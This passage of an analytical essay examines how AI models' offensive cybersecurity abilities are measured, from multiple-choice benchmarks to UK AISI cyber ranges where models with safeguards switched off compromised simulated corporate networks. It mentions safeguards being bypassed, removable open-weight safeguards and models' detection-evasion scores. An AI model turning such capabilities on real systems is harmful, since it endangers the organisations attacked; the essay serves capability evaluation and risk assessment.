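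All 12 models are now old. The newest, DeepSeek's R1, dates from January 2025, and the version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024. The pattern across the three types is still worth explaining, but the scores don't show what current models know.

### What the headline score averages

*The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* gives GPT-4o an overall score of 85.42 per cent and concludes that even the best models cover only that share of what an expert needs to know. But this score depends heavily on how many questions GPT-4-Turbo happened to write about each type of knowledge.

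| Type | Points | Questions | Share of questions | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 121 | 660 | 6.0% | 94.85% |
| Conceptual | 136 | 2,386 | 21.6% | 94.84% |
| Procedural | 88 | 8,004 | 72.4% | 81.83% |

The overall score is the average over all the questions:

(660 × 94.85 + 2,386 × 94.84 + 8,004 × 81.83) ÷ 11,050 = 85.42

If each type of knowledge counted equally, the same answers would give a score about five points higher:

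(94.85 + 94.84 + 81.83) ÷ 3 ≈ 90.5

Procedural points make up a quarter of the list but almost three-quarters of the questions, because manuals are long and longer texts cover more topics. Twelve points on web technologies and programming languages account for 4,738 questions, or about 395 each, while a factual point has between five and six. Each of these 12 points therefore counts about 70 times as much as a typical factual point, only because its documentation is longer. Weighting the three types equally would also be arbitrary, since nothing shows that an expert or an attacker relies on them equally. The separate scores are more informative than any average of them.

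The procedural score combines questions on different subjects. All the web and programming questions are procedural, and GPT-4o got about 88 per cent of them right. Its overall procedural score was 81.83, so it must have got only about 73 per cent of the other 3,266 procedural questions right. Most of those concern security tools and techniques. The gap between these two groups is about 14 points, slightly wider than the 13-point gap between procedural and factual questions. A question's subject therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it is labelled procedural or factual.

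### Statements about doing

A multiple-choice question about a procedure tests declarative knowledge, because the answer is a statement about how to do something. Suppose an exam for office technicians includes a question about which command makes a laptop request a new address. Someone who has memorised a checklist can pick the right option without ever having repaired a connection, while a technician who always requests the address through a menu may pick the wrong one.

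CSEBenchmark's team tried to test more than recall by instructing GPT-4-Turbo to frame procedural questions as problems within a scenario. The tested model still only chooses among four options, without having to identify the problem or respond to a failed command. Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, sort tests instead by what a model must do with its knowledge: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate or create. On that scale, a question about which command to use may require only memory, while fixing the laptop requires applying the same knowledge. Labels attached to topics, like CSEBenchmark's, cannot show this difference.

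Questions labelled as testing skills can mostly test knowledge, as an audit of a newer benchmark shows. Suryanto and colleagues built RedSage-Bench from 30,000 multiple-choice questions, split evenly between knowledge, offensive skills and tools. Berriche and colleagues sorted a sample of these into questions that need knowledge and questions that need analysis, and more than 95 per cent needed knowledge. They classified each question by majority vote of four language models, so some classifications may be wrong, but such errors could hardly account for the two-thirds of the benchmark labelled as skills or tools.

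If the procedural questions do test declarative knowledge, models may find them hard because the facts are rare. Everyday commands appear many thousands of times in a model's training text, but the options of a specialised forensic program appear perhaps a handful of times. Several of the CSEBenchmark results fit this explanation. At least one model scored above 90 per cent on 46 of the 88 procedural points, including basic commands for checking network connections and for displaying and searching files. No model reached 80 per cent on 24 points, most of which concerned specialised security and forensic tools. The CSEBenchmark team attributes the weak results to how seldom such tools appear in training text.

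Rarity does not explain everything. The 24 hard points include common Windows commands and SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and both appear often in training text. The questions may have drawn on obscure parts of long manuals, or models may have confused similar-looking commands. Models also got a few simple facts wrong. One question about logging in to a single machine has a fairly obvious answer, but models often missed it when the options were reordered.

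DeepSeek's two models provide another check on whether CSEBenchmark measures procedural skill. R1 is the company's V3 model after reinforcement learning, which included practice on programming problems. If the benchmark measured procedural skill, R1 should have done at least as well as V3 on the programming questions, but it scored 85 per cent and V3 scored 90. Part of the gap may come from the prompting, because R1 was tested with one style of prompt, while V3 was tested with three and kept its best result. Even so, the comparison does not support the idea that practice raises the procedural score.

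*CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested models on questions from professional certification exams, which usually have a pass mark of about 80 per cent. The best models passed the general networking exams from Cisco, a large maker of network equipment. On questions about configuring the products of Fortinet, a smaller security company, the best score was 62.4 per cent. Models could have found these questions hard because they are procedural or because the subject is rare in training text. A set of 53 questions on a formal standard for securing industrial equipment helps to separate the two explanations, because it tests terminology and structure and hardly any practical steps. Only one model passed it, with 81 per cent, so rare declarative knowledge was hard as well. Keppler and colleagues think both results are probably because training text contains little proprietary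 documentation and few formal standards. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5, date from 2025.

Results on RedSage-Bench go against the claim that procedures are harder than facts. Every model that Suryanto and colleagues tested scored higher on offensive skills than on any other category of multiple-choice question. GPT-5 got 91.4 per cent there, compared with 88.7 on general security knowledge. Every model did worst on the specialised tools in Kali, a version of the Linux operating system for security testers, where GPT-5 scored 83.1. The results on CSEBenchmark and RedSage-Bench differ on whether facts or skills are harder for models, but models do poorly on specialised tools in both, as the rare-facts explanation predicts.

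Suryanto and colleagues also wrote 240 questions that models had to answer in their own words. The order changed on these questions, with the best answers on knowledge, weaker ones on skills and the weakest on tools. Composing a procedure may be harder than recognising one in a list, in which case multiple-choice tests would hide a real weakness. The evidence is thin because there were few questions and a language model graded the quality of the answers. A written answer is still a description of what to do, but writing one is closer to doing it than choosing from a list is.

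Berriche and colleagues compared ten models on 23 security tasks, some requiring recall and others analysis. Models that did well on one task generally did well on the rest, and a single underlying factor accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in scores. Two separate abilities would produce the same result if larger and better-trained models had more of both, so this does not prove that there is only one ability. But ranking models by such tests provides little evidence of a separate procedural ability.

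### Supplying the missing knowledge

The best evidence that CSEBenchmark is useful comes from an experiment in which its team used the results to improve models' performance on other tests. If the benchmark identifies gaps that matter, filling them should help with practical problems. The team chose three existing benchmarks, two that involve finding weaknesses in code and one that involves matching descriptions of known vulnerabilities to the underlying type of fault.

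The experiment had four steps:

1. GPT-4o and three of Meta's Llama models took the three benchmarks, and the team recorded their wrong answers.
2. For each model, the team collected the CSEBenchmark questions and answers on every point where it had scored below 90 per cent.
3. A search program picked the five entries in this collection that best matched the task's instructions and added them to the prompt.
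4. The model tried again, but only on the cases it had got wrong.

Every model corrected some of its errors on every benchmark. The largest gain was by one of the smaller Llama models, whose errors on one code benchmark fell by 84 per cent, from 373 to 59. GPT-4o corrected between 9 and 25 per cent of its errors. In an example the team gives, two small models that were weak on the programming language C++ were helped to recognise unsafe code by short entries about pointers, which record where data sits in a computer's memory.

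The design overstates the benefit, because nobody checked whether the extra text also made right answers wrong. On the benchmark with the 84 per cent gain, GPT-4o had started with 595 right answers out of 1,000 and corrected 62 of its errors. If the added text had turned about one in ten of its right answers wrong, there would have been no net gain. The risk of overstatement is greatest when a question has only two possible answers, such as whether a piece of code is vulnerable, because any change of prompt that pushed a model towards the opposite answer would correct a large share of its errors.

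The experiment also had no comparison in which models answered again without help or with five irrelevant entries, and some wrong answers would probably have changed anyway. The team noticed that performance improved even though the retrieved entries did not always match the knowledge a case required. A loosely related fact can help a model retrieve knowledge it already has, as a hint reminded students of the general and the fortress, but a gain from irrelevant text would be unrelated to the gaps CSEBenchmark found.

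Even if the whole improvement is real, it does not show that the procedural questions measure skill. The team supplied short written statements, and a few of these can provide a missing fact but are unlikely to replace hundreds of hours of practice. To the extent that the entries worked, the models could already examine code but lacked a piece of information or a reminder to do so. This makes CSEBenchmark more useful as a list of what to tell a model and less convincing as a measure of procedural knowledge.

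Whether the list matters for misuse depends on how someone uses the model. Question tests are closed-book, but an agent at a computer can open a program's manual, try an option and read the error message. Gaps in its memory for rare commands may add only a few steps to its work. By 2026 Anthropic's Mythos had completed every task in CyBench, a set of hands-on security challenges, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. A novice who takes advice from a chatbot is worse off because he has to notice for himself when a recommended command does not exist.

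## Tests that ask a model to act

A hands-on test gives a model access to a computer and scores what it achieves there. In a CTF challenge, a program checks the string the model submits, and the model passes if the string is correct, regardless of how the model found it. Evaluators group challenges into sets, such as Google DeepMind's set of 50, and give a model several attempts at each challenge because it may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. UK AISI also grades its tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. The levels are technical non-expert, apprentice (less than a year's experience), practitioner, and expert (more than ten years).

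A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge leaves out most of an attack. The player knows that a weakness exists, because someone put it there, and needs only a few skills, used in isolation. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the institute moved from public challenges to its own cyber ranges because the challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and took little account of defenders who monitor their systems.

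In a range, the model has to remember what it found on one machine and use it on another. Evaluators can count the steps it completes as well as how often it finishes, so they can tell a model that stalls at the thirtieth step from one that stalls at the third. But most ranges begin after the attacker has got into the network, and until recently UK AISI deliberately built a route through each of its ranges.

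Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, divides its benchmark *CyScenarioBench* into three levels. A task tests a single ability, a path requires several steps along one branch of an attack, and a campaign simulates a whole attack with several possible routes. Irregular's staff study real incidents, map the decisions attackers faced, and build new simulated companies around those decisions. The companies have simulated employees, some easier to deceive than others, and security software that reacts to intruders. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot have read the solutions. It concedes that no simulation fully reproduces real defenders and staff, and that its measures of how errors build up over a long attack are still coarse.

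Irregular argues that tests of isolated tasks underestimate risk because they hide a model's failures at combining those tasks. But hidden failures make a model look more capable than it is, so these tests seem more likely to overestimate the risk from a model that can do every part of an attack but not the whole. Irregular also wants to use the benchmark to study novices, by tracking how much knowledge the model makes unnecessary and how much of the work it does alone. But uplift also depends on what a novice does with the model, which those figures don't measure.

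### What a pass combines

To pass any of these tests, a model has to recall facts, plan a sequence of steps, carry them out, and notice and fix its mistakes. Its performance also depends on its scaffold. Different combinations of these abilities and scaffolding can produce the same score. For example, if an exam for office technicians checks only whether a laptop is back on the network, a technician who traces the fault and one who remembers that the same socket failed last week will both pass.

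Recovering from mistakes matters most in long tasks. Suppose that a range has 32 steps, all equally hard and independent of one another, and that a model gets each step right at the first try nine times in ten. Its chance of finishing depends heavily on how many of its mistakes it can repair:

| Right first time | Mistakes repaired | Success at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
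| 90% | none | 90% | 3% |
| 90% | half | 95% | 19% |
| 90% | 80% | 98% | 52% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 72% |

The model is equally good at individual steps in every row. If it got better only at repairing mistakes, it could go from almost never finishing to finishing about half the time, and an evaluator who counted only complete solves could not tell what had changed. Repairing mistakes takes both skill and factual knowledge, since a model has to notice that a command failed and know what the error message means.

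The scaffold also contributes to the result. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in 2025, describes a gain of nearly ten percentage points from a better scaffold around the same model. A pass therefore shows that the model and scaffold together met all the task's requirements. If skill is defined as successful performance, this counts as procedural skill, but it does not show how much of the success came from remembered facts. A failure is harder to interpret because falling short on any one requirement can cause it.

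### Amazon's gap between answers and attacks

Amazon's 2025 evaluation of Nova Premier is the clearest case of developers using the distinction between declarative and procedural knowledge to interpret their own tests. Krishna and colleagues compared the model with its predecessor, Nova Pro, on a public set of questions about vulnerability types, secure programming and network traffic analysis, and on 40 public CTF challenges. They measured the share of each set that the models solved in a single response. Nova Premier improved only on the questions, so they concluded that its extra declarative knowledge had not made it better at attacking.

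Forty challenges are too few to rule out a modest improvement. A model that had improved by five percentage points would be expected to solve only two more, and bad luck on two challenges could hide the gain. Scoring only a single response also gives the model little opportunity to try again after a failure, though retrying is a large part of how people and agents solve such problems.

Nova Premier succeeded in only one of the six attempts that Krishna and colleagues examined closely. That was the simplest challenge, in which it had to recognise that a program was compressed, unpack it and run it. In one of the five failures, the model correctly planned how to rebuild a damaged encryption key but never did the arithmetic. Krishna and colleagues suspect that safety training held it back on such puzzles.

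Safety training explains a refusal better than it explains unfinished arithmetic, so the model may also have lacked some skill, but the evaluation did not separate the two explanations. Amazon's security staff also tried to get the model to help them write malicious software and find unknown vulnerabilities. They reported that its guardrails worked, but this doesn't show whether the model could have done those tasks without them. Guardrails are weak reassurance, because UK AISI reported in 2025 that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

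In the same evaluation's biology and chemistry tests, Nova Premier scored two or three percentage points higher than Nova Pro on factual questions. It gained far more on two tests of finding mistakes in written laboratory procedures, scoring 48 per cent against Nova Pro's 34 on one and 23 per cent against 10 on the other. The model had therefore improved most at procedures in biology and chemistry, while apparently not improving at them in cybersecurity. But unlike the CTF challenges, the laboratory tests required only written answers and did not require the model to act.

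### Longer tasks

UK AISI tested stronger models than Nova Premier over a longer period and found rapid progress on hands-on tasks. In late 2023, the best models succeeded in fewer than 9 per cent of attempts at apprentice-level tasks. The figure had reached 50 per cent by the time of the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task.

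Those tasks were still mostly self-contained. UK AISI published results for the first three of nine hidden strings on a range, testing each separately. Models found the easiest one increasingly often but rarely found the other two. In 2025 it was therefore reasonable to think models could perform many parts of an attack but lacked the skill to combine them.

A time horizon expresses this kind of progress as a length of time. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model can complete with a given probability. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates it in three steps:

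1. The institute assigns each task a length. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.
2. Models attempt the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens on each attempt.
3. From the success rates, researchers estimate the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, was 16 minutes. This means that the model would succeed four times in five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble those in the test. The result does not measure how long the model itself worked.

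If horizons double every d months, a horizon that starts at H₀ grows after t months to:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that models' time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about an hour and a half at the faster one. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

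Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a similar rate with the help of ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Two leading models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, could solve tasks of about three hours half the time. This result is not directly comparable with UK AISI's 16 minutes at 80 per cent, because any model can handle longer tasks if it is allowed to fail more often. The doubling times are easier to compare.

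UK AISI's measure is already close to its limit. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once the institute lifted the token limit. Without that limit, models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon.

Growing time horizons are good evidence that models can do more by themselves, but they do not show how much of the improvement comes from skill and how much from knowing more facts. An expert may need hours for a task because it demands many careful actions or because she has to read a long manual. A model that has memorised the manual does not need to spend that time reading. UK AISI also warns that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and have little trouble with others that people find hard.

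### The Last Ones

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an entire UK AISI range. It did so on The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network with 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level CTFs, which no model could complete before April 2025.

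The model failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. This failure doesn't show a gap in specialised knowledge, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office network and never reached the part that would have tested that knowledge. A later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could explain the rise from three to six on The Last Ones. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement, since no model had completed that range before, and it shows that such a failure can be overcome without the release of a new model.

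The strongest models in these tests are closed, meaning that the developer runs them and can monitor users or refuse requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run it and remove its safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot AI was due to publish its weights. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and averaged step 17, while the most capable American models averaged step 28.5. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model the previous month, had averaged step 11. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

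Kimi K3 lagged further behind on ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. The benchmark gives a model 41 known weaknesses in software inside the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards taking control of the target. Kimi K3 never got full control, while the most capable models got it on an average of 20 of the 41. Kimi K3 could still finish The Last Ones, so a model does not need that ability to get through a weakly defended network. Lacking advanced skills limits which targets a model can attack, but does not necessarily make it harmless.

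Both tests soon became less useful for comparing the best models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later in 2026, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, it scored only 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Some of the difference may come from recall, because a model can read about an old vulnerability during training but not about one that nobody had yet discovered. The newer vulnerabilities may also be harder. We can't tell which from these two scores, but they show why a perfect score on published vulnerabilities is weak evidence of how well a model would do on new ones.

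David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios in July 2026 that his company's agents had surpassed every public security benchmark within four weeks. He thinks those benchmarks cover only "the most bare bones fundamentals" and are weak evidence of whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Evaluators who rely on saturated tests therefore do not know how well the newest models would do against a defended company.

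### Zero Energy

UK AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences, which include security software on individual machines and a dedicated computer for the most powerful accounts. Unlike in the earlier ranges, the designers planted no attack route. The institute told the model only that its goal was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

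UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, after a technical fault cut a twelfth short. A model with a 78 per cent success rate would still pass 12 runs in a row about once in 20 tries, so the result shows that the success rate is high, but not that it is perfect.

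*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 of computation for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Newspapers and websites concentrated on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and is less representative than the medians.

Recall is a less convincing explanation for these results than for a high score on a public challenge, because the range was new and had no planted solution, and the models had no internet access. UK AISI says the models formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. The models used a great deal of factual knowledge about operating systems and cryptography, but a model that had only memorised facts, like Ryle's bad chess player, could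 not have done this.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but their scores on narrower tests were much closer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average scores on challenges that each test one kind of ability. On simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94. On finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the scores were 100 and 85. Small differences like these could add up over a long attack, as in the 32-step example. GPT-6 Astra may also be better at planning and experimenting, which short challenges hardly test. Either way, an evaluator who saw only GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on these challenges would have had little warning that it would fail completely on the range, or that another model would succeed so soon. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes UK AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might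 have succeeded on the range with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

The institute switched off the models' safeguards for the test. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that the institute used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Switching off the safeguards avoids the ambiguity in Amazon's evaluation, because a refusal could not be mistaken for a lack of skill. For the same reason, the results do not show what an ordinary user could get the public version to do.

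The security software worked automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or tried to remove the intruder. Zorz explains that UK AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work properly in the simulation, and that it used software updates from before September 2026. The network was small, ran entirely on the company's own machines and had no real users. Most organisations now rely partly on cloud services, which would give an attacker more ways in but also more to work through.

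A misconfigured router also gave the models an advantage that the institute had not intended. They could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into externally facing machines. They still had no passwords, but in effect they began with a foothold inside the network. Zero Energy therefore provides little evidence about the early part of the attack chain, which could still be the bottleneck. Thesis9 reports that UK AISI plans to test starts from outside and inside the network separately in the next version.

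### Whether models still lack skill

Amazon's conclusion about Nova Premier no longer describes the most capable models. With their safeguards off and no one defending the network, the two Astra models can turn what they know into a complete attack on a system they have never seen. The Zero Energy result counts against the general claim that AI models know about attacks but cannot carry them out. The unintended foothold does not fully explain that result, because the models still had to defeat the defences inside.

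Models first did well on questions, then on single challenges, and then on whole networks, but this order does not show whether facts and skill are separate abilities in a model. As with Amazon's comparison, a single general ability and progressively harder tests would produce the same order. It would also appear if models learned facts from text first and acquired skill later, as developers gave them more practice through reinforcement learning. The order fits both explanations because the tests changed in difficulty, length and format at the same time as the models changed.

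This uncertainty makes a gap between how well a model answers questions and how well it performs tasks weak evidence that the model is safe to release. Amazon treated the gap as evidence that Nova Premier was safe, and it may have been right about that model. But a gap might come from safety training that a user can bypass, a weak scaffold, or a few kinds of mistake that the next version no longer makes. Evaluators would need to know the cause to predict how long the gap would last.

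Some weaknesses have lasted longer. In Irregular's tests of evasion (avoiding detection), GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51, even though GPT-6 Astra was better at every other individual skill that Irregular reported. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily conflict with the results from Zero Energy, which UK AISI built to be well defended, because the targets were different and the models in Zero Energy had a head start. Evasion may improve more slowly because most CTFs and ranges have no defenders, so a model that practises on similar exercises gets little feedback on whether a defender would have noticed it.

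Weaker models still lack skill more generally. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, usually stalled about halfway through the range The Last Ones, and an attacker who cannot get around the safeguards on the best closed models may have to rely on a similar model. How long such attackers are limited by this lack of skill depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. Kimi K3 completed the range only about three months after the first closed model did, though far less reliably.

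Tests with active defenders would show whether the remaining weaknesses matter. Sperisen and colleagues found that agents could solve the challenges that RAND's novices could not, and they argue that evaluators now need tests with active defenders because the simpler ones have become too easy for models. They also note that these tests cost more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A model might fail against an expert security team but succeed against a small company with nobody on duty at night, so a single pass mark would not describe its skill in both cases.

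## Experiments that change what a model is told

In an ablation, researchers remove or change one part of a system, keep everything else the same and measure the effect. To test whether a model lacks written knowledge, they hold the model, its tools and the tasks fixed and vary only the text it receives. This is easier with models than with people, because a model normally starts each attempt with no memory of the last and so can face the same task under every condition. A technician who has repaired a laptop once will repair it faster the second time, with or without a checklist.

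If the model succeeds more often when given the text, it was missing a fact or a reminder that text can supply. If its success rate doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have already known the material, found it out from the computer as it worked, or lacked an ability that no document can give it.

### Hints for exam questions

An early experiment of this kind, *Meta-Cognitive Analysis*, compared two sorts of hint by testing 32 models on 13 sets of questions about arithmetic, common sense and academic subjects. GPT-4 turned the reasoning behind each answer into a declarative hint, which listed the facts needed, and a procedural hint, which gave a general plan without specifics. For a question about the area of a round table, the facts might include the formula for the area of a circle, and the plan might be to find the radius before applying a formula. Listing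 the facts in the order they are used would give away the plan, so the researchers added irrelevant facts and shuffled the list.

They scored each hint by the share of errors it removed:

score = (error rate without the hint − error rate with the hint) ÷ error rate without the hint

The facts helped more than the plans on all but three of the 13 sets, two of elementary arithmetic and one of common-sense questions. On one of the arithmetic sets, the plans removed more than twice as many errors as the facts, but on the easiest high-school mathematics questions the facts removed nearly four times as many as the plans. The researchers suspected that their models were too weak to follow a plan for a complicated problem.

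This result is now mainly of historical interest. The models were from the generation of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and they answered questions without using a computer. For some common-sense questions, the fact a model needs is almost the answer, which gives declarative hints an advantage they would not have in a long task.

### Fifteen challenges and four amounts of documentation

In *STRIATUM-CTF*, Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues (2026) ran an ablation on an agent that attacks computer systems. *When Skills Don't Help*, by members of the same group at Florida State University, reanalyses the results as a test of Agent Skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can open when it needs them.

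The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a fixed set of security tools. It attempted each of 15 CTF challenges three times with each of four amounts of documentation, for a total of 180 runs. Each run lasted up to an hour, and the model had the documentation from the start. A run counted as a success only if the model produced a working solution that recovered the hidden string.

| Documentation | Lines | Successes | Success rate |
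|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the tools only | 55 | 35 of 45 | 77.8% |
| Tool descriptions and lessons from earlier sessions | 1,478 | 37 of 45 | 82.2% |
| Tool descriptions and templates for solving challenges | 1,976 | 38 of 45 | 84.4% |
| All of these, with guides to using them | 4,147 | 39 of 45 | 86.7% |

The success rate rose by 8.9 percentage points between the least documentation and the most. With 45 runs in each condition, the 95 per cent margin of error on that difference is:

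1.96 × √(0.778 × 0.222 ÷ 45 + 0.867 × 0.133 ÷ 45) ≈ 0.157, or 15.7 points

The confidence interval therefore runs from −6.8 to 24.6 points. The results are compatible with documentation lowering the agent's success rate by almost 7 points, having no effect, or raising it by almost 25 points. An experiment this small could easily miss a useful effect, so the lack of a significant result does not show that documentation is useless.

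The challenges were also too easy to show much improvement. The agent solved nine of the 15 on every attempt in every condition, so more documentation could not improve its results on those. On the other six, its success rate rose from 44.4 per cent with the least documentation to 66.7 per cent with the most. That 22-point difference would be important if it were real, but it comes from 18 runs in each condition and is not statistically significant either.

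Much of the rise came from a single challenge, which the agent solved three times out of three with the full documentation and never otherwise. Without that challenge, the agent succeeded in 35 of 42 attempts with the least documentation and 36 of 42 with the most. Another challenge required an approach that the agent's tools did not suggest, and the agent succeeded only once it had the templates, which described that approach. On a third challenge, the agent did worse with more documentation, succeeding three times with the least and once with the most. The person running the experiment noted that with the fullest documentation the agent sometimes "forgets things and ignores instructions".

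*When Skills Don't Help* also argues that even a real gain of 8.9 points would not justify roughly 60 times as much documentation. That may be good advice for a company that pays for thousands of runs, but it has little bearing on misuse, because an attacker with a valuable target would probably pay for the extra tokens. The full documentation is about 36,000 tokens, which is short compared with the 2.5 million that UK AISI allowed for each attempt in its time-horizon tests.

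### Feedback as a substitute for instructions

The Florida State group suggests that its agent needed few instructions because it could use the computer's responses to correct its mistakes. According to this feedback hypothesis, written procedures help less when the environment gives better feedback. Good feedback is consistent for the same action, clear and structured, and early enough for the agent to change course. A technician who swaps a cable and sees the light come on does not need a checklist to know that the repair worked. If she is setting up a backup that nobody will use until a disk fails, a checklist could prevent a mistake that she would not discover for months.

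*When Skills Don't Help* derives three predictions. Documentation should help more if researchers replace the structured tools with ordinary command-line output. It should help less on tasks with immediate checks than on tasks with delayed ones. And it should help when it contains information the model cannot get from the environment, but reduce performance when it contradicts what the model observes there.

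The study tested none of these predictions, because all four conditions used the same tools and gave the same feedback. The group acknowledges that its results would look the same if the challenges were too easy. The study covered 15 challenges, but a later paper, *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026), describes it as covering more than 120 tasks. The paper also describes the study as "proving" that the value of written skills falls as feedback improves, although the study never varied the feedback.

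*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) varied the feedback given to an agent that wrote and revised programs for a simulated robot. The programs succeeded 25 per cent of the time when the agent learned only how each attempt had ended, and 52 per cent when it received a report on every meaningful step. The reports did not help every model. Of two models that began with success rates of about 45 per cent and received the same reports, one improved to 74 per cent and the other stayed at 46. The experiment shows that feedback can help a capable model a great deal, but it did not test whether good feedback makes written instructions unnecessary.

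### The contrast with SkillsBench

The main evidence that written procedures help comes from SkillsBench, which tests agents on tasks with and without Agent Skills. An earlier version reported an average gain of 16.2 percentage points, which *When Skills Don't Help* contrasts with the 8.9 points it found. But the confidence interval around 8.9 includes 16.2, so the two results may not differ.

The current version of *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and scaffold. Skills raised the average success rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. These agents had far more room to improve than the one at Florida State, so a fairer comparison is the share of failures that the documents removed. That share was about a quarter in SkillsBench and 40 per cent in the CTF study, where failures fell from 10 to 6. On this measure the CTF study found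 the larger effect, despite its negative title, though its counts are small.

SkillsBench probably overstates how much a typical document helps. Its reviewers rejected tasks on which Skills made no measurable difference, and they chose Skills from the best quarter of those available. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes that nearly all the evidence for Skills comes from tests in which somebody has picked the right one for the task, whereas an agent in ordinary use must choose from whatever its owner has installed. SkillsBench also had no condition in which agents received irrelevant text of the same length, so some of the benefit may have come from having more text.

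The average gain on cybersecurity tasks was 18.9 points, slightly more than across all tasks, so the results do not suggest that the subject as a whole is an exception. But there were only seven of these tasks, mostly defensive, such as repairing known vulnerabilities and detecting intrusions, and the results varied widely. With Skills, agents went from never solving one intrusion-detection task to solving it 81.5 per cent of the time, but their success rate on another monitoring task fell by 7.4 points.

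The distribution of gains across tasks in SkillsBench fits the feedback hypothesis better. Skills helped most when the final check tested details that the agent could not work out for itself. In one task, agents had to use river data to identify places at risk of flooding. Hardly any succeeded without a Skill, but 68.5 per cent did when a Skill named the statistical method that the US Geological Survey uses. The wrong method runs without an error message, so the agents had no way to detect their mistake. In a CTF, by contrast, an agent can detect that it has not finished because it has not found the string.

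Length may also matter. In SkillsBench, the longest documentation raised success by only 0.7 points, compared with about 20 for short and medium-length documents, although only five tasks had documentation that long. In the condition that gave it the most information, the Florida State agent received everything at once, so it may have had the kind of long document that helped least in SkillsBench.

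### Knowing the weakness and failing to exploit it

An ablation counts successes but does not show what went wrong in the failures. Tarun Koyalwar, a researcher at the security company ProjectDiscovery, read the failed runs. He had models from Anthropic and three Chinese developers attack 54 deliberately vulnerable websites with no source code, no hints and only a brief instruction. *Watching Agents Work*, the write-up of his 2026 talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, covers 54 failed runs, which matches the number of websites by coincidence. The model failed to find the weakness in only one of these runs, and in 46 it attacked the right weakness but could not complete the attack.

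The mistakes were often basic. One model named the right vulnerability and technique three times in 40 turns and did something else each time. Another worked out every stage of an attack and failed because of one wrongly encoded character. A third read the correct machine name in a file, then sent its requests to a different machine 24 times in a row. Koyalwar concludes that the bottleneck for these models is "getting from knowing to doing".

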